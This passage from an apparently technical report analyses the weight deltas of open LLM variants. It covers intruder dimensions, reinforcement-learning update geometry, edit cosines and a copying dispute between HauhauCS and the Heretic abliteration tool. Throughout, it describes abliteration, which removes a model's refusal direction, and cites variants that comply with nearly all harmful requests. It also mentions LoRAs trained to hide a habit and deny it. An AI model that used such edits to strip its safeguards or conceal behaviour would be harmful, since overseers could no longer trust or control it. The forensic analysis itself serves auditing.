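The LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, while the fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared for LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 LoRA trained on mathematics had none. When the researchers kept the scaling factor α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, even very large ranks produced intruder dimensions.

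Intruders also affect what a model forgets. In one rank-256 model, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. *VeFA* (2025) later found intruders across several language tasks in RoBERTa-large, a smaller model, and reported that even when a layer has few intruders, they can carry much of the update's energy.

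Xie and Alanwar worked out when an intruder should appear. They treat the update as a strong piece pointing in a random direction and calculate how strong it must be to stand out from the singular values σᵢ that W already has. For a square matrix with p singular values, their threshold simplifies to

θ = p / Σ [z / (z² − σᵢ²)]

where z is a number slightly larger than the largest σᵢ. An intruder appears once the largest singular value of the LoRA's delta exceeds θ. The threshold depends only on the base.

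To test this, they scaled 18 LoRAs up and down and recorded the scale at which intruders appeared in each layer. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two in 82% of cases, but assigning every layer its LoRA's median threshold does equally well (83%). Unlike the median, the predicted threshold also predicted which layers would contain intruders at the LoRA's normal strength, with an average AUROC of 0.89. Intruders tended to appear at somewhat lower scales than predicted.

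The theory also explains why full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over hundreds of directions. In the two models that Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned, the strongest relevant piece typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

Finding many intruders suggests a concentrated update such as a LoRA, but their absence doesn't rule one out. With the same recipe and a rank of 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91% of the layers of Mistral-7B, 8 to 17% of those in Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo-2. Halving the learning rate reduced the figure for Mistral to 27%. When the base is available, the delta is better evidence, because the delta from a rank-256 LoRA has a rank of at most 256 whether or not the LoRA creates intruders.

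### Reinforcement learning and the principal directions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared public models trained this way with models trained by supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B and other models, reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the leading directions only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The size of the deltas may account for part of this difference, since a smaller delta can't move the singular values as far.

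Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each base matrix from the components with the largest singular values and called the largest entries of the result the *principal weights*. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and weights of small magnitude more often. It also left 36% to 92% of all weights exactly the same, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning.

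BF16 rounding would produce a similar pattern, because small updates survive more often in small weights. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the effect more visible, but argue that the base model's geometry causes it. They rotated or reordered some matrices of Qwen3-4B-Base in ways that preserve its outputs, then trained it. In the altered layers, the changed weights overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level. But these alterations also move the small weights to new positions, so rounding would produce the same result.

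The researchers examined five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For two runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one layer, the averages were between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Unrelated makers who apply reinforcement learning to the same base will therefore change many of the same weights.

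"Rank one" means something else in some work on reinforcement learning. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved a checkpoint after every one of 500 training steps. For each tensor, they flattened the 500 deltas into rows, stacked them and applied SVD to the stack. One component was enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's gain in mathematics. Training therefore moved each tensor along an almost straight line, which is compatible with a delta of any rank. If three successive deltas are I, 2I and 3I, where I is a large identity matrix, their flattened rows are multiples of each other, so the stack has rank one even though each delta has full rank. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a rank-one delta between the base and final models.

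### When a LoRA and an abliteration have the same spectrum

Singular values can't distinguish an abliteration from a rank-one LoRA. If a LoRA has B = −a r and A = rᵀW, its product BA exactly equals the abliteration delta. Heretic stores its single-direction edits in this form, as an adapter, so finding an adapter file doesn't show that anyone trained it.

Trained LoRAs can also come close to rank one. In a 2025 report cited by Zhu and colleagues, Schulman found that rank-one LoRAs can match full training in reinforcement learning. LoRAs with a higher nominal rank can also end up close to rank one. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* examined LoRAs that had been used to train a hidden habit into a model and then train the model not to admit it. In the adapter shown in detail, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, which means a top-1 energy of at least 50%. Another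 LoRA, trained to instil 52 different biases, had much higher stable ranks. A narrow training goal may therefore be enough to make one singular value dominate.

The singular vectors provide a better test. In an abliteration, the row of the rank-one piece must be a multiple of rᵀW, whereas a LoRA can learn any row. The test computes Wᵀu from the base matrix W and the delta's left singular vector u, then measures its cosine with the right singular vector v. The cosine is −1 for an abliteration, and about 0.016 in magnitude by chance for an unrelated row of 3,840 numbers.

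For example, suppose a LoRA changes the W from the worked example by −r × (2, −3) instead of −r × (3, 2). The delta has rows (−1.2, 1.8) and (−1.6, 2.4). It has the same only nonzero singular value, √13, and the same left singular vector, r, but (2, −3) is perpendicular to (3, 2), so the cosine is 0. Abliteration removes W's component along r, while this LoRA changes it from (3, 2) to (3, 2) − (2, −3) = (1, 5), which is longer.

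Agreement between matrices is supporting evidence for abliteration. If a maker removed one direction from a whole layer, the o_proj and down_proj deltas have the same left singular vector, apart from sign. A LoRA learns a separate B for each matrix, and nothing in the method makes their columns match. The strength a, which is the singular value divided by ‖Wᵀu‖, should also be plausible for every edited matrix.

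Some abliterations will not pass the test cleanly. Null-space methods, like the one used for jwest33, are designed to leave certain inputs unaffected, which would probably make the row differ from rᵀW. If an edit removed several directions, each row of the delta should be a mixture of the rows r₁ᵀW to rₖᵀW, so the test has to compare subspaces. Passing the test shows that the maker removed a direction, but not what the direction represents. The treadon-disin variant of Gemma 4 E4B, whose maker wanted to remove hedging, could pass as easily as a variant made to stop refusals.

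## Measuring how far two variants' edits overlap

To find out whether two variants of the same base are related, one has to compare their deltas with each other, because their raw weights are almost parallel however their makers edited them. If two edits each have relative size ε and are roughly perpendicular to the base weights, the cosine between the two variants' weights is

raw cosine ≈ (1 + ε²c) / (1 + ε²)

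where c is the cosine between the edits themselves. At a relative edit size of 2%, two identical edits give a raw cosine of 1, two unrelated edits give 0.9996, and two exactly opposite edits give 0.9992. Every possible relationship between the edits falls within a thousandth of 1, while c itself ranges from 1 to −1.

### Edit cosine and slope

The *edit cosine* of a tensor is the cosine similarity between the two variants' deltas for that tensor:

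c = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

Here ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The edit cosine is defined only for tensors that both variants changed, because a delta of zero has no direction. The median cosine over these tensors is a common summary for a pair of variants. The alternative is to join all of each variant's deltas into one edit vector and compute a single cosine, which counts unchanged tensors as zeros and gives more weight to large deltas.

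Cosine ignores length, so a second number has to record how strong one edit is relative to the other. The *regression slope* is the multiplier b that brings bΔ₁ as close as possible to Δ₂:

b = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ / ‖Δ₁‖² = c × ‖Δ₂‖ / ‖Δ₁‖

If Δ₂ is half of Δ₁, the cosine is 1 and the slope b is 0.5. The squared cosine, or R², is the share of Δ₂'s squared length that bΔ₁ accounts for. A cosine of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the squared length unexplained, and a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%.

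### The cosine of two single-direction edits

Suppose two makers abliterate the same matrix W. One removes the direction r₁ at strength a₁ and the other removes r₂ at strength a₂. Their deltas are −a₁r₁(r₁ᵀW) and −a₂r₂(r₂ᵀW), each a column times a row. For two matrices of this form, the sum of the products of matching entries is the dot product of the columns times the dot product of the rows:

⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ = a₁a₂ (r₁ · r₂)(Wᵀr₁ · Wᵀr₂)

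The deltas have lengths a₁‖Wᵀr₁‖ and a₂‖Wᵀr₂‖. Dividing by both lengths cancels the strengths and leaves

c = (r₁ · r₂) × cos(Wᵀr₁, Wᵀr₂)

For example, suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the two directions are r₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and r₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Then Wᵀr₁ = (3, 2) and Wᵀr₂ = (2.6, 2.2), and the cosine between these is 12.2 / (3.606 × 3.406) = 0.993. The edit cosine is therefore 0.96 × 0.993 = 0.954.

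The full deltas give the same answer. At strength 1, Δ₁ has rows (−1.8, −1.2) and (−2.4, −1.6), and Δ₂ has rows (−2.08, −1.76) and (−1.56, −1.32). The products of matching entries add up to 11.71, and 11.71 / (3.606 × 3.406) is 0.954.

If the second maker had used half the strength, every entry of Δ₂ would be half as large. The cosine would still be 0.954, but the slope would fall from 11.71 / 13 = 0.90 to 0.45. The slope equals a₂/a₁ when the two directions are identical. Otherwise it also reflects the mismatch between them, so swapping the variants doesn't simply invert it. At equal strengths, for example, fitting Δ₁ from Δ₂ gives a slope of 1.01, not 1/0.90 = 1.11.

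Without both numbers, a reader can easily mistake a difference in strength for a difference in direction. In *Qwen3 VL 4b Heretic*, DreamFast compared edits from three trials of Heretic on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that also accepts images. The edited models' KL divergences from the base were 0.028, 0.043 and 0.065. DreamFast attributes this spread to differences between the trials in the exact orientation of the refusal direction, but does not report the cosines between the edits.

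The sizes of the edits explain the spread about as well. Multiplying the number of changed tensors by the square of the mean edit norm gives roughly 117, 194 and 271 for the same three trials. The largest is 2.3 times the smallest, which is also the ratio between the largest and smallest KL divergences. The trials may well have found different directions too, but we can't tell from the KL divergences.

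### Why a low edit cosine can hide similar directions

The formula for c contains the similarity of the directions twice, once directly and once after multiplication by Wᵀ. If W writes equally strongly in every direction of the residual stream, and its rows are perpendicular, the two factors are equal and

c = (r₁ · r₂)²

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 then produce edits with a cosine of 0.25, and two with a cosine of 0.2 produce edits with a cosine of 0.04. This is only a rough guide, because real matrices don't treat all directions equally. In the worked example, the factor involving W is as high as 0.993 because the rows of W point partly the same way.

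For rank-one edits, the dot product of the two deltas' left singular vectors is a more direct test, because it equals r₁ · r₂ up to sign and does not depend on W.

### Subspace overlap

An edit with several directions requires a comparison between spaces. The *subspace overlap* takes the k strongest singular vectors of each delta and measures how far the two spaces they span coincide. *Principal angles* describe this relationship. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The overlap is the mean squared cosine of these angles, which works out as

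overlap = (1/k) ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖²

where the columns of V₁ and V₂ are the two sets of singular vectors and the norm is the Frobenius norm. It is 0 for perpendicular spaces and 1 for identical ones.

The overlap expected by chance is about k/d. V₁ᵀV₂ has k² entries, each the dot product of two unit vectors with d numbers. For random vectors, the square of that dot product averages 1/d, so the k² squares add up to about k²/d, and dividing by k gives k/d. For five directions in the 3,840-dimensional stream of Gemma 4 12B, that is 0.0013.

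The overlap depends on whether it is calculated from the left or right singular vectors. In o_proj and down_proj, the left singular vectors show what the edit changes in the residual stream, and the right ones show which inputs trigger the change. With k = 1, the worked example has a left overlap of 0.96² = 0.92 and a right overlap of 0.993² = 0.99.

Subspace overlap also discards information that the edit cosine keeps. Reversing the sign of one edit turns a cosine of 1 into −1 but leaves the overlap at 1. Two deltas, one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), act on the same input direction but produce perpendicular outputs. Their right overlap is 1, their left overlap is 0, and their edit cosine is 0.

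### What counts as chance

Two abliterations that removed random directions from a 3,840 by 3,840 matrix would have an edit cosine of about 0.0003, because each factor in the formula would be near 1/√3,840, or 0.016. Two random matrices of that size would have about the same cosine. Real variants can score far higher even when they are unrelated, because their makers start from the same weights and often want the same result.

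In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) made 15 separate full fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B with the same training settings, each on 585 transcripts of one player's role in a text game. They then compared the five strongest right singular vectors of the weight deltas in the feed-forward matrices. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.0015 on average. Models trained on different games overlapped by 0.239, about 160 times as much, and models trained on two roles of the same game overlapped by 0.406. The same-game overlap was higher than the different-game overlap in all 96 matrices.

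The high overlap between different games probably comes from the base model. Each token's contribution to a matrix's gradient is a column times the matrix's input, so the right singular vectors of a fine-tuning delta are built from inputs. Some patterns are strong in the base's residual stream regardless of the text, and they will influence the delta of almost any fine-tune. The shared transcript format and settings may also have increased the overlap. An overlap of 0.24 between two fine-tunes is therefore not evidence that one derives from the other, even though it is far above k/d.

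Edit cosines were much lower than overlaps in the same experiment. For five pairs that Momentè and colleagues report in detail, the cosine over the whole model was between 0.020 and 0.129. The two roles in the word game Taboo had an overlap of 0.357 but a cosine of 0.074. A high cosine requires the deltas to agree on inputs, outputs and relative strengths across all their components, not just the five strongest, so unrelated fine-tunes are less likely to reach a high cosine than a high overlap.

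Abliterations need a different baseline because two makers who look for a refusal direction in the same model, with similar prompts, may find nearly the same one. On a model card that FriendliAI hosts, DreamFast reports cosines from 0.13 to 0.9995 between independent Heretic runs on one base. Two abliterations can therefore have a very high cosine without copying, or a fairly low one even when the same program made both. The best baseline for a disputed pair is a set of variants known to be independent, made from the same base by the same kind of method.

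### Exact copies among the Gemma 4 E4B variants

This ambiguity doesn't arise for two pairs in Abliterlitics' comparison of 23 Gemma 4 E4B variants. One is Infinimind and trevorjs, which changed the same 84 tensors and have bit-for-bit identical weights. Infinimind's publisher credits TrevorJS, so this is an acknowledged copy. Comparing the tensors byte by byte, or comparing their checksums, can confirm that the weights are identical. An edit cosine of 1.00000 can't, since the same edit at a different strength would also score 1.

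The behavioural tests nevertheless gave the two copies slightly different scores. Trevorjs complied with 397 of 400 harmful requests and infinimind with 394, and they scored 88.3% and 87.9% on the mathematics test GSM8K. Because the weights are identical, the gap must come from the test runs or from other files in the download, such as the template that formats a conversation, although DreamFast describes it as "same weights, different safety at the refusal threshold". A gap of about this size between two other variants might not come from their weights either.

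The edits in the Bendernina and physshell variants have a cosine of 0.99999 across 345 tensors, and neither publisher credits the other. If two deltas have equal length and cosine c, their difference is √(2(1 − c)) times as long as either delta, which here is less than half a percent of its length. DreamFast concludes that the two variants are the same model. A second round of saving or conversion could have produced the remaining difference. The cosine can't show which publisher came first, or whether both started from someone else's upload.

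### Near-zero cosines among the Gemma 4 12B variants

The ten abliterations of Gemma 4 12B gave the opposite result. Abliterlitics measured edit cosines over the tensors that both variants in a pair changed, and they were near zero for every pair. The prithiv variant, for instance, had a cosine of 0.06 or less with each of the others. DreamFast concludes that the makers produced all ten independently.

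The figures rule out copies, and they rule out one variant's edit making up much of another's in the tensors they share. At a cosine of 0.06, the direction of one edit accounts for only 0.4% of the other's squared length. The comparison could still miss a small inherited edit underneath a much larger new one.

The low cosines don't show that the makers used different programs. Prithiv and coder3101 come from Heretic, the variant named heretic uses another of Heretic's methods, and the maker of trevorjs built on Heretic's code. DreamFast calls the rank-one edits of this family "geometrically identical", but this can be true only of their rank, because edits with fully identical geometry would have a cosine of 1.

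The removed directions may still be related despite the low edit cosine. If the matrices act on all directions about equally, an edit cosine of 0.06 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.24 between the directions, which is 15 times the typical value for random directions in 3,840 dimensions. For the rank-one variants, comparing the left singular vectors would show whether the makers found partly the same direction.

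Some of the pairs also have few tensors to compare. Heretic changed one tensor in each of 16 layers, and huihui changed two in each of six layers. The two variants can share at most six changed tensors, so their cosine is based on very little of either model.

The two merged LoRAs in the comparison had cosines between 0.0001 and 0.007 with every other variant, and 0.007 with each other. Ilya626 made both with the same method, rank and target matrices, so this is another case where a low cosine does not rule out a common maker.

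Rounding may have lowered that figure considerably. If each merged Gemma delta had a cosine of only 0.26 with its trained update, as in Sandha and colleagues' experiment, and the rounding errors were unrelated, two adapters with a cosine of 0.1 would produce merged deltas with a cosine of 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.007. Comparing the unmerged adapters would avoid this problem.

### How a shared history raises the cosine

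Two variants will also have similar deltas if both descend from a third that already differed from the base. Suppose the shared change has length 3, and each maker then adds a change of length 4 that is perpendicular to the shared change and to the other maker's. In suitable coordinates, the deltas are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). Their cosine is 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36, although the makers' own changes do not overlap. Subtracting the shared ancestor instead of the base leaves (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), whose cosine is 0.

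Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, measured this effect in a real model. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four successive stages: mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. They saved a checkpoint after each stage, subtracted the original base from all four, and computed the cosines over the whole network:

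| Checkpoint after | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Search | | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Customer service | | | 0.98 |

The cosine is 0.98 because the last checkpoint contains all the changes in the one before it, plus a further change that is small by comparison. If that further change is perpendicular to the earlier ones, a cosine of 0.98 implies that it is about a fifth as long as all of them combined. The high cosine therefore doesn't show that customer service and instruction following require similar changes.

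Wang and colleagues then removed the effect of the shared earlier training and compared only the changes that reinforcement learning had made in each stage. The cosines between these four changes were all between −0.004 and 0.004. By this measure, the stages moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and the high values in the table came from the shared earlier training.

The history may not explain all of the 0.57, however. If the customer-service stage's change had been perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between the search and customer-service checkpoints would equal the ratio of their deltas' lengths. From the mathematics row, that ratio is 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36, so the changes made by the complete stages must have been somewhat related. Both stages began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of tool use, which the comparison of reinforcement-learning changes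 leaves out. In these experiments supervised fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did, so it could easily account for the rest.

Choosing the wrong base creates the same kind of false similarity. Suppose a developer's step from the pretrained model to the chat model is five times as long as the edit in each of two uncensored copies of the chat model, and all three changes are perpendicular. Subtracting the pretrained model from both copies gives a cosine of 25 / 26, or 0.96, while subtracting the chat model gives 0. A high cosine between two variants is therefore weak evidence that their edits overlap until someone has confirmed the immediate base, and it helps to repeat the subtraction with any known intermediate model that both makers could have used.

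### Disjoint edits, split distributions and conversion noise

Measuring only shared tensors can make two mostly separate edits look alike. The heresy and mythos variants of Gemma 4 E4B each changed 34 tensors but have only 14 in common. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each edit's squared length that lie in the shared tensors, then

whole-edit cosine = shared-tensor cosine × √(s₁s₂)

If all the deltas were equally long and the shared ones had a cosine of 0.9, the whole-edit cosine would be 0.9 × 14/34, or 0.37. A report on a pair of variants should give the cosine for the tensors that both makers edited, the cosine for the whole edits, and the number of shared tensors.

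The overlap percentage also depends on the total used as the denominator. Two of DreamFast's Heretic trials changed 54 and 50 tensors and had 43 in common. DreamFast gives the overlap as 86%, which is the share of the smaller set, but the same 43 tensors are 70% of the 61 that at least one trial changed.

Edits to different layers can still remove the same direction. If one maker removes r from layers 10 to 15 and another removes the same r from layers 20 to 25, the edits have no changed tensor in common, so the whole-edit cosine is 0. But the writer matrices all add to the same residual stream, so the left singular vectors of the weight deltas can be compared across layers, and in this example they would match apart from sign.

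A median can hide a split between tensors that match and tensors that don't. In the comparison of a Heretic variant with one by HauhauCS, the median cosine over 57 tensors is 0.966, although seven of them are near zero and the other 50 are above 0.9. The median of such a distribution is also unstable. If 29 of 57 tensors have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 28 have a cosine of 0, the median is 0.95, but moving one tensor to the lower group makes it 0. A histogram shows both groups, and a list of the tensors in each shows whether the mismatches belong to particular layers or types of matrix.

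Finally, conversion noise can make unrelated variants match perfectly. If two people convert their models with the same program, every matrix that neither edited gets the same rounding errors, so its edit cosine is exactly 1. If most of the changed tensors contained only this noise, as in HauhauCS's Qwen3-4B variant, two unrelated variants would have a median cosine of 1 over all their changed tensors. Applying the noise floor to both variants before computing any cosine removes these false matches.

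## Deciding whether one variant was derived from another

A high edit cosine on tensors that both makers actually edited shows that the edits are alike, but not why. One maker may have started from the other's file, both may have run the same program separately, or different programs may have arrived at the same direction. Anyone who alleges that weights were copied has to show that the other two explanations fit the evidence worse.

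### What each explanation predicts

If the second maker started from the first maker's file, the two deltas from the base obey

Δ₂ = Δ₁ + D

in every tensor, where D is whatever the second maker changed. Wherever the second maker changed nothing, D is zero and the two edits are identical. A tensor can return to its base values only if D happens to equal −Δ₁. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the base and 0.98 in the first variant. If the second maker leaves it alone, it is still 0.98, not 1.00. Stacking can therefore add tensors to a footprint but will hardly ever remove any.

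Separate runs of one program can produce edits with almost any cosine similarity to each other. p-e-w explains in *Heretic* that the program computes one candidate direction per layer from the base model's responses to example prompts. It then searches for the best way to apply them, using either one direction everywhere or a separate one for each layer. According to Heretic's *How it works*, the search makes 200 trials, the first 60 at random, and the user picks one of the best. Two people who use the same prompts start with the same candidates but may end up with nearly the same edit or very different ones.

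Separate trials can also change nested sets of tensors. When DreamFast compared trials on Qwen3-VL-4B, all 54 tensors that one trial changed were among the 62 that another changed.

If different programs find the same direction, the deltas' left singular vectors should agree, while the choice of tensors and the strength in each layer follow each program's own habits. Rounding then limits the cosine. Saving a matrix in BF16 shifts it by about 0.15% of its length. For two edits of 2.5% that have the same direction but different strengths, and so mostly unrelated rounding errors, the cosine is about

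1 / (1 + (0.0015 / 0.025)²) ≈ 0.996

| Explanation | Cosine on shared tensors | Footprint of the later variant |
|---|---|---|
| Started from the other's weights | 1 wherever the later maker changed nothing | Contains the earlier footprint |
| Same program, separate runs | Anywhere from near 0 to near 1 | May match, overlap or be nested |
| Different programs, same direction | High, up to about 0.996 if strengths differ | Follows each program's own pattern |

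A maker can also copy another variant's settings instead of its weights. Code excerpts in *reaper-abliteration analysis* show that Heretic lists the chosen trial's settings on the model card it generates. Anyone who reused those settings on the same base should get nearly the same edit without using the other variant's weights.

### The HauhauCS variant of Qwen3-4B

In April 2026 DreamFast compared HauhauCS's uncensored Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a Heretic variant of the same base. HauhauCS had described their technique as private. The Heretic variant came from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic and publishes as p-e-w. DreamFast also ran Heretic four more times on the same base and compared each result with HauhauCS's edits. The model card, which FriendliAI hosts, gives these results for the 57 tensors that Weidmann's variant changed:

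| Compared with HauhauCS | Median cosine | Tensors above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weidmann's Heretic variant | 0.966 | 50 |
| Fresh run 1 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Fresh run 2 | 0.826 | 0 |
| Fresh run 3 | 0.825 | 0 |
| Fresh run 4 | 0.465 | 0 |

DreamFast put the probability that HauhauCS started from Weidmann's weights at about 60 to 65%, and the probability that it was derived in some way from Heretic at 80% or more. DreamFast gives no calculation for either figure. Its main argument is that HauhauCS's edits are closer to Weidmann's (0.966) than any fresh run's are (0.862 at most).

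However, in *reaper-abliteration analysis*, DreamFast gives 0.862 for a different comparison, as the highest cosine between a fresh run and HauhauCS. The table gives 0.826 for that comparison. The two numbers have the same digits in a different order, so one may be a mistake for the other. If 0.862 should have been 0.826 throughout, DreamFast has not reported how close the fresh runs came to Weidmann's variant. Either way, 0.966 is the highest value.

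### Three more numbers from the same two quantities

DreamFast supports the cosine with three "stacking metrics" for the 50 closely matching tensors: a slope of 1.06, an R² of 0.926 and a residual ratio of 0.35. The residual ratio is the length of the difference between the two edits, divided by the length of HauhauCS's edit.

For a single tensor, all three follow from the cosine c and the ratio of the two edits' lengths. R² should be 0.966² = 0.933, close to the reported value. Dividing c by the slope b gives the length of Weidmann's edit relative to HauhauCS's, q = 0.966 / 1.06 = 0.911, and

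residual ratio = √(1 + q² − 2cq) = √(1 + 0.830 − 1.761) ≈ 0.26

Only the length ratio is new information. HauhauCS's edits are about 10% longer than Weidmann's, and a separate run could produce that difference as easily as modifying a copy could.

The reported residual ratio of 0.35 is also too high. Using the cosine of 0.962 implied by the reported R² raises the expected ratio only to 0.28. With a cosine of 0.966, a ratio of 0.35 would require a slope of about 0.80 or 1.32. The discrepancy may come from averaging, because medians and means over 50 tensors need not be consistent with each other. A tensor with a cosine of 0.90 has a residual ratio of at least 0.44, so a few such tensors would raise the mean. Figures for each tensor would show whether averaging explains the discrepancy.

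### The seven tensors that match the base

The cosines between Heretic's and HauhauCS's edits are high for 50 tensors and near zero for seven. According to the model card, those seven are among the 203 tensors in HauhauCS's variant that differ from the base only by conversion noise, so their cosines are near zero because they compare Heretic's edits with rounding errors. This is a simpler explanation than DreamFast's, which calls the split "the key finding" and suggests in *reaper-abliteration analysis* that HauhauCS kept about 50 of Heretic's edits and "either skipped or re-derived the remaining 7".

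The split disappears once a noise floor is in place. HauhauCS edited 50 of the 57 tensors that Weidmann's variant changed, and no others. All 50 edits closely match Weidmann's.

This pattern is evidence against copied weights. If HauhauCS had started from Weidmann's file, the seven tensors would still contain Heretic's edits, which average about 2.5% of a tensor's length. But the tensors match the original Qwen model, apart from conversion noise. To get that result from Weidmann's file, HauhauCS would have had to restore the seven tensors from the base, which is possible with a merging program but has no obvious purpose.

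The same problem affects DreamFast's suggestion that HauhauCS trained a LoRA on top of an already abliterated model and that most of the LoRA stayed near zero. A near-zero LoRA would have left Heretic's edits in place.

A separate run of Heretic explains the seven tensors more easily. Heretic varies the strength of its edit across the layers, separately for the attention and feed-forward output matrices, so a slightly narrower range of layers would leave out a few of each. HauhauCS edited about 29 attention and 21 feed-forward matrices, compared with 33 and 24 in Weidmann's variant. Finding the missing matrices at the ends of Weidmann's ranges would support this explanation.

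The 50 matching tensors don't look like plain copies either. Unmodified copies would have cosines of 1, and copies changed only in strength would reach about 0.996. The median is 0.966, so HauhauCS's edits differ from Weidmann's in direction as well as strength. If both makers removed a single direction, and the matrices treat all directions about equally, the two directions have a cosine of about √0.966, or 0.98.

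A closer look at the singular values could test whether HauhauCS added a second edit on top of Heretic's. DreamFast reports a clean rank-one structure, but at the usual precision this is consistent with either one edit or two. Weidmann's rank-one edits explain about 93% of the energy in HauhauCS's, so in both cases the top-1 energy must be at least that high and the effective rank must be 1. A single edit of this size should have a top-1 energy of about 99.6% after rounding. In two of DreamFast's Qwen3-VL-4B trials, every edit had between 99.2% and 99.7%. A value near 93 to 95% would suggest that HauhauCS's variant contains two edits.

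### What four fresh runs can show

A baseline of four runs is too small for a firm conclusion. If HauhauCS's variant were a fifth separate run of the same procedure, all five would be equally likely to be the closest to Weidmann's, so HauhauCS's would come first one time in five. As in Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test, the chance of a false alarm can't go below 1/(n + 1) with n baseline runs, so getting it down to 5% takes 19 runs, and 1% takes 99.

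Two of the four runs may also be nearly identical, which would leave only three distinct runs. DreamFast found cosines from 0.13 to 0.9995 between independent runs, and the pair at 0.9995 is probably fresh runs 2 and 3, since they have almost the same cosine with HauhauCS.

If the two runs were independent, the 0.9995 shows that separate runs can match each other better than HauhauCS's variant matches Weidmann's. But the figure is suspiciously high. If both runs were saved in BF16, their edits can agree this well only if most of their rounding errors also match, which requires strengths within about 1% of each other. Two random searches over continuous settings would rarely come that close. The runs may have shared a random seed or resumed the same saved search, which is worth checking.

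The DreamFast project compared HauhauCS and Heretic variants of five base models and found such an overlap on only one. If separate runs matched this well one time in ten, the chance of at least one match in five comparisons would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A simple calculation shows how much the final probability depends on these judgements. Suppose that copying and a separate run seem equally likely at first, and that copying always produces a match this close while a separate run does so one time in five. The cosine then raises the probability of copying from 50% to 83%. If seven of the original edits would be missing from one in 20 copied variants but from half of separate runs, their absence lowers that probability to 33%. These inputs are guesses, but the missing edits should lower DreamFast's estimate considerably.

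Many people also use Heretic independently of one another. Weidmann, posting as -p-e-w-, wrote that people had published more than 1,300 Heretic models within three months of the tool's release, over a third of all abliterated models ever published.

### Whether HauhauCS's tool came from Heretic

DreamFast makes a separate accusation about software. The Python package reaper-abliteration was published in February and March 2026, with HauhauCS listed as copyright holder, and is no longer on the public package index. DreamFast recovered six of its eight known releases from the index's file servers and compared the code with Heretic 1.2.0.

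In *reaper-abliteration analysis*, DreamFast reports that the Reaper package shares all seven of Heretic's module filenames and 31 function names. It also contains 30 of the 32 phrases Heretic uses to recognise refusals, including odd fragments such as "i an ai". According to a comment beside that list, its layout avoids duplicating "line-for-line with any fork". DreamFast concludes that Reaper is a fork of Heretic that someone probably superficially rewrote with a language model.

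Some of the listed similarities are weak evidence, such as the use of the same popular libraries. The shared fragments and unusual names are much harder to explain by chance. But DreamFast's estimate that about 60% of the package is Heretic's core can't refer to lines of code. By the comparison's line counts, Heretic has about 2,750 lines and Reaper about 8,000, so even a complete copy of Heretic would make up only about a third of Reaper.

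Weidmann examined the recovered code at DreamFast's request and said "with certainty that this package was plagiarized from Heretic". He also alleged that the package violates Heretic's licence, the AGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the original copyright notices and the same licence. Weidmann knows the code better than anyone, but he isn't neutral, because he holds the copyright and published the model that HauhauCS allegedly copied. DreamFast nevertheless lists him as an independent source. The other source it lists as independent tested a HauhauCS model's benchmark scores, which are irrelevant to where the code came from.

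HauhauCS does not appear to have replied publicly to the accusation. On 6 March 2026, before DreamFast published the accusation, a user asked HauhauCS about their methodology, and they answered, "Not for now. But may change in the future." They had also written on Reddit that they used different approaches for different architectures.

Three claims here each need their own evidence. The code comparison strongly supports the claim that Reaper derives from Heretic. The claim that HauhauCS used Reaper to make the Qwen3-4B variant is an inference. DreamFast acknowledges in *reaper-abliteration analysis* that HauhauCS never named the tool, and that the link rests on names in the package, the name of a chat server and the timing of releases. The model card presents this link as fact. The claim that HauhauCS started from Weidmann's weights rests on the weight comparison.

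Evidence for the first two claims makes the third less necessary. According to DreamFast's comparison, Reaper has the same default prompts as Heretic and searches the same range of layers for a direction. A separate Reaper run would therefore start from much the same candidates as Weidmann's run and could easily choose a similar one. DreamFast gives this explanation elsewhere on the card: the search "converged on the same solution Heretic uses by default". This explanation is an alternative to copied weights, so it can't support the 60 to 65% estimate.

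The distinction also affects what HauhauCS would have done wrong. DreamFast argues that the AGPL covers the tool's source code and not the weights of models made with it. A licence violation in Reaper would not show that any HauhauCS model contains someone else's weights.

### The Heretic and Huihui variants of Qwen3.5-9B

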